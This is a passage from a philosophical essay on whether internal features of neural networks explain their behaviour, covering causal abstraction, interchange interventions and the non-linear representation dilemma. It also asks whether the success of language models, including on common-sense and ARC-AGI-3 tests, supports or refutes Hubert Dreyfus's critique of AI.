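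Later that year, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic showed how separate entries can belong to one curved feature. They studied how the same model breaks lines in text of a fixed width, which requires it to track how many characters are already on the line. Its activations follow a curved path as the count rises, and each entry in a family is active along one stretch of that path. The network then compares this curve with a similar one for the line's width to estimate how much room is left. Either the entries or the curve can describe this, but the curve is simpler and explains why the entries have a certain order. This helps to explain why dictionaries divide features differently, since a curve can be cut into pieces in many ways.

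These studies are good evidence that trained networks compute with features in at least some tasks, and that some of those features correspond to things people recognize. The Dreyfuses called the results of the search for such features "equivocal" in 1988, and it has gone much better since. But the readable network in Anthropic's study was an approximation, and the researchers had to add terms for the part of the activity that their features missed. They reported that the graphs gave them a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. For the rest, the missing part could be features that the method failed to find, or computation that doesn't use separate features.

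## Can a feature explain behaviour if its effect depends on context?

In the experiment with Dallas, the Texas features led to "Austin" only because the prompt asked for a capital. If it had asked for the state's largest city, the same features would presumably have helped produce "Houston". Their effect depends on context, yet they seem to explain the answer in both cases. Several influential accounts of explanation support this judgement, because they don't require the parts of an explanation to have the same effect in every context.

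### Parts that interact weakly

Herbert Simon gave one such account in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), years before he and Newell stated their hypothesis about symbols. He called a system nearly decomposable if its parts interact weakly enough for us to study them separately. His example was a building with thick walls between rooms and thin partitions dividing each room into cubicles.

Suppose a temperature difference between cubicles in the same room halves every ten minutes, while a difference between rooms halves every 24 hours. The cubicles in room A start at 24 and 16 degrees, and those in room B at 14 and 10. After an hour, both cubicles in A are close to 20 degrees, and a prediction that ignored room B would be off by only about 0.1 degrees. After a day, A has cooled to 18 degrees and B has warmed to 14. To predict this we need room B's average temperature, but not the temperature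 of each of its cubicles. We can therefore explain most of what happens in one room without knowing much about the other, even though the rooms affect each other.

Simon expected complex systems to have this structure if they evolved in steps. He imagined two watchmakers whose watches have 1,000 parts. One has to start again whenever someone interrupts him, while the other assembles stable groups of ten. If there is a 1% chance of an interruption at each part, the first completes about 4 watches in every 100,000 attempts, while the second completes about 90% of his groups. The argument applies less clearly to neural networks, because training adjusts all the connections together and an interruption doesn't undo earlier progress. Simon also admitted that we might largely fail to understand complex systems without this structure, so our success with the systems we do understand is weak evidence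 about the rest.

In a system with what Wheeler calls continuous reciprocal causation, parts interact as strongly across subsystems as within them, so the system isn't nearly decomposable. Whether brains are like this is an empirical question. But near decomposability can't be the whole defence of features, because it doesn't cover cases like a staircase light with two switches, where the effect of putting one switch up or down depends completely on the position of the other.

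### Causes that work across a range

In *Making Things Happen* (2003), the philosopher James Woodward argued that one thing causes another if intervening on the first would change the second in at least some circumstances. The relationship explains more if it holds across a wider range of interventions and backgrounds, but it doesn't have to hold in all of them. For example, the weight on a spring explains how far the spring stretches, although the usual formula fails once the spring is overstretched.

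A cause can be more or less stable depending on how we describe its effect. "Raising the lower switch turns the light on" is true only when the upper switch is down. "Moving the lower switch turns the light on or off" is true wherever the upper switch is, though not in a power cut. So a feature may seem to depend heavily on context until someone finds the right description of what it does. A follower of Dreyfus can reply that in everyday life no such description holds for long. On Woodward's account, that would make features poor explanations of everyday behaviour but would not rule them out in principle.

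### Representation and success

Woodward's account can show that an internal state makes a difference, but not what the state represents. Nicholas Shea argues in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) that a system has a task if it reliably produces an outcome, and evolution, learning or its own survival has favoured it for doing so. In his view, an internal state represents a condition if it correlates with the condition or mirrors its structure, and this relation helps explain how the system succeeds at the task.

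A female cricket finds a mate by his song. Activity in the nerve cell for her left ear correlates with vibration of her left eardrum, and also with a male being on her left. The second correlation explains why turning left leads to a mate, so on Shea's account the activity represents the male's direction. If an experimenter plays a recording from the left, the activity misrepresents a male as being there. The correlation only has to hold in the circumstances in which crickets have found mates. This partly answers Brette's worry about codes that work only under controlled conditions, because the relevant conditions are those of the animal's own history. But if a system uses the same state for two tasks, the state may represent something different in each, so context can affect what a feature means as well as what it does.

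### Why decoding isn't enough

A feature can explain behaviour only if the system uses it. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) adapts three criteria for representation from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. A pattern of activity represents a property if it carries information about the property, the network uses that information for its task, and the pattern can misrepresent the property. Decoding the property from the activity tests only whether the pattern carries the information.

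*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of information that a model contains but does not use. Suppose we copy a language model and add one neuron, which is at +1 when the subject of a sentence is feminine and −1 when it is masculine. A probe can read gender from the neuron perfectly, but the model behaves exactly as it did before because the neuron has no outgoing connections. To discover that the neuron is idle, we have to change its activity and observe that the model's behaviour stays the same.

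### Copying a state from one run to another

Setting a neuron to an arbitrary value may put a network in a state it never reaches by itself. An interchange intervention reduces this risk by using a value the network has produced. The researcher runs the network on two inputs, copies one internal state from the second run into the first, and lets the first run continue. If that state encodes the proposed feature, the researcher can predict what the output should be.

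Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, illustrate this with a task from research on animals and children. The input is two pairs of objects, and the right answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. One hypothesis is that the system first works out whether each pair matches and then compares the results. In a simplified version of their network, each object x is 0 or 1:

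h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2), h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)

h3 = ReLU(x3 − x4), h4 = ReLU(x4 − x3)

y = ReLU(h1 + h2 − h3 − h4) + ReLU(h3 + h4 − h1 − h2)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The network answers "yes" if y is 0. The proposed feature is "the first pair matches", which the network represents by h1 and h2 both being 0.

| Run | h1 | h2 | h3 | h4 | y | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First input: 1, 0 and 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | no |
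| Second input: 1, 1 and 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | no |
| First input, with h1 and h2 from the second | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |

After the copying, the network has "the first pair matches" from the second run and "the second pair matches" from the first. If the proposed feature is right, the network should now answer "yes", and it does, although the answer to each original input was "no". Other proposals about what h1 and h2 store fail this test. If they stored only the first object, copying them would leave the answer as "no", because that object is 1 in both inputs. If they stored the final answer, the result would also be "no".

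There are only 16 possible inputs, so we can check the prediction on all 256 ordered pairs of them. It is right every time, which rules out luck. Yet the feature "the first pair matches" has no fixed effect on the answer, since it leads to "yes" if the second pair matches and to "no" if it doesn't. So a feature can explain behaviour even when its effect depends entirely on context, provided that its meaning and the rule for combining it with other features stay the same.

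Trained networks seldom keep a feature in a few dedicated units. In a network trained on the same task, Geiger and colleagues had to rotate the space of activations, copy some of the new coordinates, and rotate back. Distributed alignment search finds the rotation by adjusting it until the network's outputs match the algorithm's predictions as often as possible. If a network and an algorithm agree under all such interventions, researchers call the algorithm a causal abstraction of the network. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that this agreement doesn't by itself determine where the network represents each variable. Researchers also need a mapping from the network's activity to the algorithm's variables.

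### Any algorithm in any network

A rotation is a simple mapping, but a mapping could be far more complicated. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if we allow every reversible mapping, any algorithm that solves a task is a causal abstraction of any network that meets these conditions:

1. Its possible inputs can be put in a numbered list, as texts and digital images can.
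2. No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
3. Each layer has some possible activations that would produce each output.
4. It has enough units and layers, in a suitable order, to match the steps of the algorithm.
5. It solves the task.

The second and third conditions are idealizations, but the paper argues that real networks come close to meeting them. The second means that each input can be identified from its activations, so a mapping can work like a lookup table, identifying the input and returning the value the algorithm would give the feature. Copying that value into another run may create a combination of values that no real input produces. The mapping can translate this combination into any activations that lead to the answer the algorithm requires, and the third condition guarantees that such activations exist. The mapping thus performs the computation we wanted to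 attribute to the network.

Geiger and colleagues compare this theorem to older arguments by Hilary Putnam and John Searle, who claimed that ordinary physical objects implement almost any computation if "implement" is defined loosely enough. David Chalmers replied that the object's parts must also have the right causal relations. The new theorem is harder to answer because its mappings pass causal tests. It also supports the Dreyfus brothers' complaint that anyone can describe a network in terms of "highly abstract features".

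Sutter, Minder and colleagues found this problem in experiments with language models. They gave the models sentences in which two people, say Juana and Kristi, find a mango and one of them gives it to someone. The proposed feature was whether the giver is the first or the second person mentioned. With complex mappings, interchange interventions succeeded perfectly even in models with random connections, which can't do the task and so don't meet the fifth condition. But a mapping trained on some names failed when tested on others.

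The theorem also doesn't guarantee that anyone can find the mapping. On the task with two pairs, the researchers tried an algorithm that starts by storing the first object. Even their complex mappings gave the predicted answer only about half the time, which they attribute to the mappings' limited capacity.

### Which mappings should count?

Researchers usually allow only linear mappings, such as rotations. They have good reason to, since a layer of a network, like a neuron, can easily use any feature that a weighted sum recovers. In the mango experiment, linear mappings also improved roughly as the model learned the task, while the most complex ones worked from the start. Sutter, Minder and colleagues find this suggestive but say they cannot use it to justify the restriction formally.

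Requiring features to be linear would miss some real ones. Róbert Csordás and colleagues found small networks that store a symbol's position in a sequence by the size of an activity pattern instead of its direction. Geiger and colleagues knew of no such case in a large language model, but one may still be found.

Linear mappings can also find features that aren't there. Suppose g is the activity of the idle gender neuron, now at +3 for feminine and −3 for masculine, and n is a direction that makes the next verb plural when it is positive. Two sentences, one about a man and one about a woman, both have n = −1, so both get singular verbs. We now describe the activity by two new coordinates, p = g + n and q = g − n:

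- The man's sentence has p = −4 and q = −2.
- The woman's sentence has p = 2 and q = 4.
- Copying p from the woman's sentence to the man's gives p = 2 and q = −2, so g = 0 and n = 2.

The model now continues the man's sentence with a plural verb because the new coordinate has connected an idle neuron to a direction that controls something else. This could be mistaken for evidence that the model has a rule that feminine subjects take plural verbs.

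Sutter, Yao and colleagues found such a false feature in a real language model, using mappings only slightly more flexible than rotations. They also studied a more plausible feature in Llama 3.1 8B, which was whether an addition requires carrying a one. Copying "no carry" from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81, and interventions of this kind often worked. Yet when they removed the two dimensions involved, the model's accuracy at addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. This suggests that the model doesn't normally add this way, though it isn't conclusive, because networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

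Geiger and colleagues propose judging a mapping by how well it predicts behaviour in new cases. If a child compares two pairs by working out whether the items in each pair match, then after practising with shapes and faces she should also succeed with arrows, provided she can tell up from down. In language models, Jing Huang and colleagues found that locating a variable in this way helped predict whether a model would succeed on variants of a task, such as one with a price in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars.

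This standard is more principled than linearity because it follows from why we want an explanation and doesn't assume how networks store information. It rules out a lookup table that fails on new names, but not the false gender rule, which also worked on sentences the researchers had held back for testing. So we also need evidence that the network uses the feature when nobody intervenes, such as worse performance when we remove it. An untrained network is another useful control, because if a mapping finds the algorithm there too, the algorithm probably comes from the mapping.

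These requirements are reasonable, but a feature can meet them to different degrees, and no theorem sets how many new cases it must cover or how much damage removing it must cause. Linearity is best treated as a working assumption that has been productive so far.

### One true set of features?

If the standards come in degrees, several sets of features may meet them. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, consider this normal. Biologists explain the same animal by its organs, its cells or its molecules, and none of these is the only correct way to divide it. Williams and colleagues recommend judging a way of dividing a network by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. On this view, sparse autoencoders haven't necessarily failed if those of different sizes find different features.

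Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that a trained network contains a unique explanation of its own behaviour. A proposed explanation is faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps, as well as its outputs, match the network's. But they accept that the best explanation for us depends on our concepts, purposes and how much precision we want. The two papers therefore disagree less about method than about whether there is a single explanation underlying the many useful ones.

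The theorem creates difficulties for both views. Whether an explanation's intermediate steps match the network's depends on the mapping between them, so Ayonrinde and Jaburi must restrict the allowed mappings before faithfulness can pick out one explanation. Williams and colleagues can accept many explanations, but they need a reason to reject the false gender rule, which supports intervention very well. They can reject it because they also require prediction and causal understanding, provided the predictions concern new situations and the causes are those at work in normal operation. Their position is therefore easier to defend at present, though this doesn't prove that there is no unique explanation.

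### How much does the holist win?

Holists are right that a part has its meaning only within a whole. Activity in the cricket's nerve cell represents the male's direction only because of how the rest of the cricket uses it, and h1 and h2 represent a match only because of how the network combines them. But a part can get its meaning from the system and still keep that meaning in every situation the system encounters. Dreyfus needs the stronger claim that the meaning changes with the situation.

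Williams and colleagues distinguish the vehicle of a representation, which is the internal state, from its content, which is what the state represents. The vehicle can change while the content stays the same, as when a mouse's neural activity patterns for an odour drift but the mouse still recognizes the odour. A change in content, as in the face cells that switch codes, is a bigger problem for defenders of features, because they must then explain how the rest of the brain keeps track of the change.

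If features are graded, local and approximate, they no longer have to be discrete, independent or context-free, or to account for all of cognition. Of the five claims about elements, only a version of the claim that they are explicit remains. On this version, an identifiable internal state makes a predictable difference to what the system does within some range of situations. This claim isn't empty, because experiments can refute it, and it contradicts the view that features explain nothing about skilled or intelligent behaviour.

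Leibniz and Minsky hoped for elements from which someone could construct an understanding of new situations. Local features do not provide this. They let a researcher explain a task after choosing it, but the system has to cope with situations that nobody has chosen for it. If its features change meaning from one range to another, it needs some way to respond to the change, and the relevance problem returns.

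The defence would also fail if the ranges became too narrow. Suppose a system handles 1,000 situations. A feature with one rule that covers 900 of them, plus a list of exceptions, explains a great deal. Having a separate feature for each situation would only list what the system does. Ayonrinde and Jaburi connect understanding with compression, although they note that a compressed file needn't help anyone understand its contents. A defender of features should therefore expect the number of rules to grow much more slowly than the number of situations, while Dreyfus should expect it to grow almost as fast in everyday life.

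## Does the success of language models count for or against Dreyfus?

Hubert Dreyfus died in 2017, the year researchers at Google introduced the transformer. People have since cited the success of the language models built on it both for and against him. They can do so partly because he and his brother made two separate claims in 1988, one about programs built from hand-written facts and rules and the other about networks that learn.

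Dreyfus and Dreyfus thought that hand-written programs were failing because there is no theory of everyday life to write down. But they didn't predict that networks would succeed. They wrote that network research "may simply be getting a deserved chance to fail", and that the problem of common sense might stop it too.

Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus worried about how neural networks generalize. A network that has learned to respond in a certain way to some inputs should respond the same way to new inputs of the same type, but the examples alone don't determine the type. The sequence 1, 2, 4 continues with 8 if each number doubles, and with 7 if the gaps grow by one. If a network answers 7 when its designer expected 8, we could say that it failed to generalize or that it had learned a different type. Most people share a sense of which answer is reasonable. A designer can build a network that generalizes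 only in approved ways, but the brothers argued that such a network would show the designer's intelligence and lack the common sense to adapt to other contexts.

They suggested that a network might need the size, architecture and initial connections of a human brain. To learn from its own "experiences" rather than from a trainer who specified the right associations, it would also have to share our needs, desires and emotions, and have a humanlike body that could move and get hurt. In *Dreyfus on AI*, Sharkey (2023) quotes a stronger statement from one of Hubert Dreyfus's later essays, about the "insoluble problem of a disembodied mind responding to what is relevant".

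### How "bank" changes with its sentence

Engineers train a language model to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word, in a huge collection of text. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, explain how a transformer uses the other words in a text to interpret a word such as "bank". A toy version with two numbers per token, one for money and one for rivers, shows the main steps for "the muddy bank":

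1. The model looks up a vector, or list of numbers, for each token. This vector is the same in every sentence. Suppose the one for "bank" is (1, 0.5), which leans towards money.
2. A component called an attention head computes a "query" from "bank" and a "key" from each token so far. It multiplies the query by each key, entry by entry, and adds the results to get a score. Suppose the scores for "the", "muddy" and "bank" are 0, 2.08 and 0.
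3. The head turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. The weight of token j is exp(s_j) divided by the sum of exp(s) over all the tokens, where s is the score. Here the exponentials are 1, 8 and 1, so the weights are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1.
4. Each token also supplies a "value", the information it can pass on. If the value is (0, 2) for "muddy" and (0, 0) for the others, the weighted sum is (0, 1.6).
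5. The head adds this sum to the original vector, and "bank" becomes (1, 2.1), which leans towards rivers.

In "the savings bank", if "savings" gets the same score as "muddy" did and has the value (2, 0), "bank" becomes (2.6, 0.5) instead. The rules for computing queries, keys and values come from training and don't change between sentences. A real model has thousands of numbers per token and many heads in each of its many layers. Between the attention layers, other layers process each token separately. They can combine "Golden Gate" with "bridge", for example, and add the fact that the bridge is in San Francisco.

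This process avoids the regress of frames because the model doesn't have to identify the type of situation before it can tell which words matter. One attention head scores each token against all earlier tokens in parallel, which takes about 500,000 scores for a text of 1,000 tokens. That would be impractical for a robot that considers implications one by one, but it suits a chip that does many calculations at once. An active feature for the bridge directly activates what the network has learned to associate with it, so the model doesn't have to search a list of stored facts. As with the global workspace, learning mostly explains why the relevant items are selected.

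Words in a transformer do not contribute independently, because how much "muddy" contributes depends on which other words compete with it for weight. Words are context-free only when they enter the model. Only the input and output tokens are discrete, since everything between them is graded. What a model has learned is partly explicit, in that researchers can find identifiable states for many features, but much of it is present only tacitly, in the weights. Whether features are sufficient to explain everything a model does depends on the strong linear representation hypothesis, which remains unproven.

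In the toy example, the second number stands for rivers in both sentences. Context moves "bank" along directions whose meanings stay fixed, so there are still context-free elements, but at a lower level than words, much as in Smolensky's example of coffee. We assumed in the example that these meanings stay fixed. In real models, as we saw, directions keep their meaning only approximately and over limited ranges.

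### Tests of common sense and relevance

Sharkey collects several of Dreyfus's examples of how a situation determines what words mean. "Stay near me" means one thing to a child in a crowd and another to a fellow astronaut on the moon. A child outside a pet shop who says she wants "it" means the dog, not the window. In 2012, Hector Levesque and colleagues turned this kind of problem into a test called the Winograd schema challenge. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", "it" is the trophy. Replacing "big" with "small" makes "it" the suitcase without changing the grammar, so grammar can't settle what "it" refers to.

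According to *Transforming Agency. On the mode of existence of Large Language Models* (2024), researchers have declared this test obsolete, and models have also passed WinoGrande and HellaSwag, two tests designed to be harder. The same paper cites evidence that larger models and further training may not remove every weakness, and could make the remaining errors harder to predict. The tests are public, so some questions may have been in the models' training data. Even so, programs without bodies now regularly use everyday facts to work out what a sentence means, something Dreyfus argued in 1965 that no digital computer could do.

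These tests make relevance easy to judge in one respect, because almost everything in such a short question is relevant. In 2024, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple added irrelevant details to school arithmetic problems. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The answer is 190, but some models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Such details lowered the accuracy of every model tested, by up to about 65%. This fits the brothers' point about types. Every number matters in most school problems, so a model that learns to use every number has generalized from its examples, though not in the way a person would. The result is weak evidence about the models of 2026, which are far better at mathematics.

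ARC-AGI-3, a more recent and more demanding test, consists of puzzle games that leave players to discover for themselves what matters. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* describes it as a test of whether AI agents can "adapt on the fly to novel interactive environments". When the test launched in March 2026, the best model scored 0.50%. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the new model scored 62.7% with the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games.

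Some of this improvement may be due to better memory rather than better judgement about what matters. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved all six levels of one game when it could keep its previous reasoning and condense the record of a long session. No leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level. However, the standard harness that Astra used lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. Choosing useful notes itself requires judging what is relevant, since the model has to pick them before the game has played out.

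With a different harness, which OpenAI's competitors cannot use, Astra scored 99.9%. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Astra beat the human standard for efficiency on 96% of levels and needed 51.7% fewer actions than people on average. It also reports ARC Prize's caution that closed puzzle worlds, in which the same action always has the same result, don't capture the open-ended complexity of real life. Dreyfus would have called them microworlds. Programmers supplied the relevant facts in the microworlds of the 1970s, but Astra had to find out what mattered by playing. Its score is therefore evidence that it can work out what is relevant within a world where only a limited number of things can matter.

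### Did the networks prove him right?

On one reading, language models vindicate Dreyfus because they succeeded only after researchers gave up writing facts and rules by hand. Components' *Building Heideggerian AI* even claims that his 1972 book helped build the philosophical foundations of deep learning, the use of networks with many layers. That is doubtful as history, because Dreyfus and his brother Stuart wrote that research on networks drew its inspiration from neuroscience, not philosophy, and they credited Donald Hebb's work on how neurons learn and Frank Rosenblatt's early networks.

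The success of language models supports two of Dreyfus's claims. He said for decades that listing the facts of everyday life would fail, and the systems that now handle everyday language don't contain such a list. He also thought a network might learn to respond to situations without anyone first producing a theory of them, and networks have since done so.

But the success of language models also supports Papert's rival explanation, that early programs knew too little, since the models improved greatly as engineers trained larger networks on more text. Papert was wrong only if he assumed that programmers would have to write the knowledge down. This success also doesn't prove that a symbolic program with common sense is impossible, though there is now less reason to try to write one.

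The vindication is weaker still for Dreyfus's claim that the everyday world has no context-free elements. The brothers hoped networks would show that people can act intelligently "without having a theory of that world". Beckmann and Queloz argue almost the reverse about language models. They take understanding to consist in grasping connections, an idea they trace partly to Wittgenstein, and they distinguish three levels of it:

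- Conceptual understanding: the model forms a feature that connects many appearances of one thing. One feature for eyes responds to the word in several languages, to the colon in a typed smiley face, and to lines of code that draw eyes.
- Understanding of the state of the world: the model connects features into facts, such as that Marie Curie was a physicist, and keeps track of changes.
- Principled understanding: the model replaces memorized facts with a compact mechanism that connects them.

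The third level is the hardest for Dreyfus. In grokking, a network first memorizes its training examples and then, much later, suddenly begins to get new ones right. Its internal complexity usually falls at the same time. This reverses the order of the Dreyfuses' five stages, which lead from rules to particular cases. But most of the clearest examples come from arithmetic, and the brothers never denied that arithmetic has a theory. Beckmann and Queloz also find that models use shallow rules of thumb alongside the deeper mechanisms, so a model that has found a principle in one area may rely on memorized cases in another.

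If Beckmann and Queloz are right, language models still use elements, but they learn them in training instead of having people write them by hand. Dreyfus could repeat the objection he and his brother made, that such features don't amount to a theory. But even if he is right about that, his argument succeeds only against the people who tried to write the elements down.

### A machine without a body

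The opposite reading is that language models refute Dreyfus, because they handle everyday contexts despite being digital and having no bodies. In *What Can Computers Do Now?*, Schuering and Schmid write that recent progress has exceeded even optimistic forecasts and that computers now solve some image and text tasks at a human level.

To judge Dreyfus by the success of language models, we first need to know what he predicted. Martin and Williams (2025), in *What ChatGPT still can't do (but we might do with it)*, found that in 1965 he called chess "uncomputable" in practice, but also said that a computer can in principle solve any problem if the data and rules are explicit, as they are in chess. They were examining the popular story that he said computers would never play good chess. The story that he thought no computer could beat a ten-year-old began with his accurate report that one particular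 program had lost to one.

Martin and Williams think Dreyfus's real mistake was in how he reached his conclusion about chess. He considered the ways a computer might play. It could search every possible continuation, which would take far too long. It could use a mathematical shortcut, like the one that guarantees a win in the matchstick game nim, but nobody had found one for chess. Or it could narrow its search with rules of thumb from experts, but he thought experts can't state what they know.

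Deep Blue, the IBM computer that defeated the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, supplemented its search with 700,000 stored grandmaster games. When a position from one of these games came up, it checked which moves the masters had played, how often, how strong the players were and who had won, and gave a bonus to the moves that did well. Sometimes it played such a move without any search. The masters didn't have to explain their know-how, because the computer could use the record of their games.

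In 1988 the Dreyfus brothers considered networks that learn from associations chosen by a trainer and networks that learn from their own experience. They overlooked the way a language model first learns, which is from text written by people with bodies and needs. Each next word in that text is an example of what somebody found appropriate to say. A recipe that warns the cook about a hot handle records what matters to someone who can get burned, and a model can learn from the warning even though it can't be burned. Engineers then usually train the model further on people's ratings of its answers, which is closer to learning from the brothers' trainer.

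Martin and Williams go too far when they describe Deep Blue's stored games as an early "large language model". Deep Blue could use a game only if the exact position came up again, whereas a language model has to generalize to sentences that nobody has written before, and it often does so in ways that people find reasonable. The brothers' condition about the body concerned only networks that learn from their own experiences, so language models don't refute it. But they do undermine the idea behind it, that only a creature like us could share our sense of what is appropriate. The later remark about an "insoluble problem" has no such condition, and it now looks false.

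Dreyfus could still say that the models only reproduce a sense of relevance found in human text and have none of their own. If so, they should fail wherever text gives no guidance. The games in ARC-AGI-3 come close to this because they are new to the player. Astra did well on them, which counts against the prediction unless the model had practised on very similar games. Physical work that people rarely describe, such as helping in an unfamiliar kitchen, would be a harder test because language alone might give much less guidance.

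He could also point out that the brothers were discussing whether a network would generalize as people do. The kiwi problem shows that a model can match people on most problems of a kind and still make a mistake that no attentive adult would. A better model that avoids this mistake may still differ from us elsewhere. So it remains open whether a network would need a humanlike body to generalize exactly as we do, but that claim is much less interesting than the claim that relevance requires such a body.

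### Nothing at stake

Both readings judge models by what they can do. In *The Metaphysics We Train*, Shakeri (2026) accepts that the models succeed as engineering and that attention can pick out relevant features without a regress, but argues that they still lack what Heidegger called care. In Shakeri's view, people's choices matter to them because their time is limited and they will die. A model does not face death, so nothing is at stake for it when it calculates relevance.

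Shakeri says this helps explain some failures. Suppose a hospital uses an algorithm to decide who gets treatment, and the algorithm cuts costs by denying care to expensive patients. The usual explanation is that its designers gave it the wrong objective. Shakeri adds that the algorithm has no standpoint from which to question whether it should be optimizing at all, while a manager who follows a similar policy may at least feel that something is wrong. The obvious objection is that animals are optimizers too, since on one theory their brains constantly minimize prediction errors. Shakeri replies that a zebra does this as part of a life it can lose, whereas a model does nothing more than minimize error.

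This is a plausible account of a difference between zebras and models, but a poor explanation of the failures. Shakeri concedes that care is not a causal alternative to the statistical explanations. A designer who wanted to prevent the hospital's mistake would change the algorithm's objective and wouldn't need to make the algorithm mortal. A language model can also produce the objection that a hospital shouldn't rank patients by cost, since people have often written it. If Shakeri replies that the model doesn't mean it, then the lack of care no longer explains why a system fails to raise the objection.

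Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate*, connect care more closely to behaviour. They argue that a transformer relates words only to other words, without the sense of time and practical concern that steadies human understanding, and so will inevitably produce fluent falsehoods. For example, a model asked how Galileo influenced Aristotle may invent an answer, although Aristotle lived some 1,900 years earlier. They admit that leading models are now less likely to make this mistake, but say the improvements only mask the underlying limit. If every improvement counts as a mask, it is hard to see what result could count against their argument. Their claim that the transformer doesn't encode chronology is also doubtful, because Beckmann and Queloz cite a study that found features for historical periods in Llama 2, a model from 2023.

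This reading is faithful to Dreyfus in one way, since he also cared about stakes. Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus wrote in 1988 that intelligence "has to be motivated by purposes in the organism" and by goals from its culture. But they mentioned needs and vulnerability to explain the ability to tell which responses are appropriate. Shakeri still emphasizes needs but accepts that attention can find what is relevant without them, so they no longer explain that ability. Whether anything matters to a model is then a separate question about what kind of thing it is, which no test of common sense can answer. To make stakes part of his original argument again, Dreyfus would have to name something that a system with nothing at stake cannot do.
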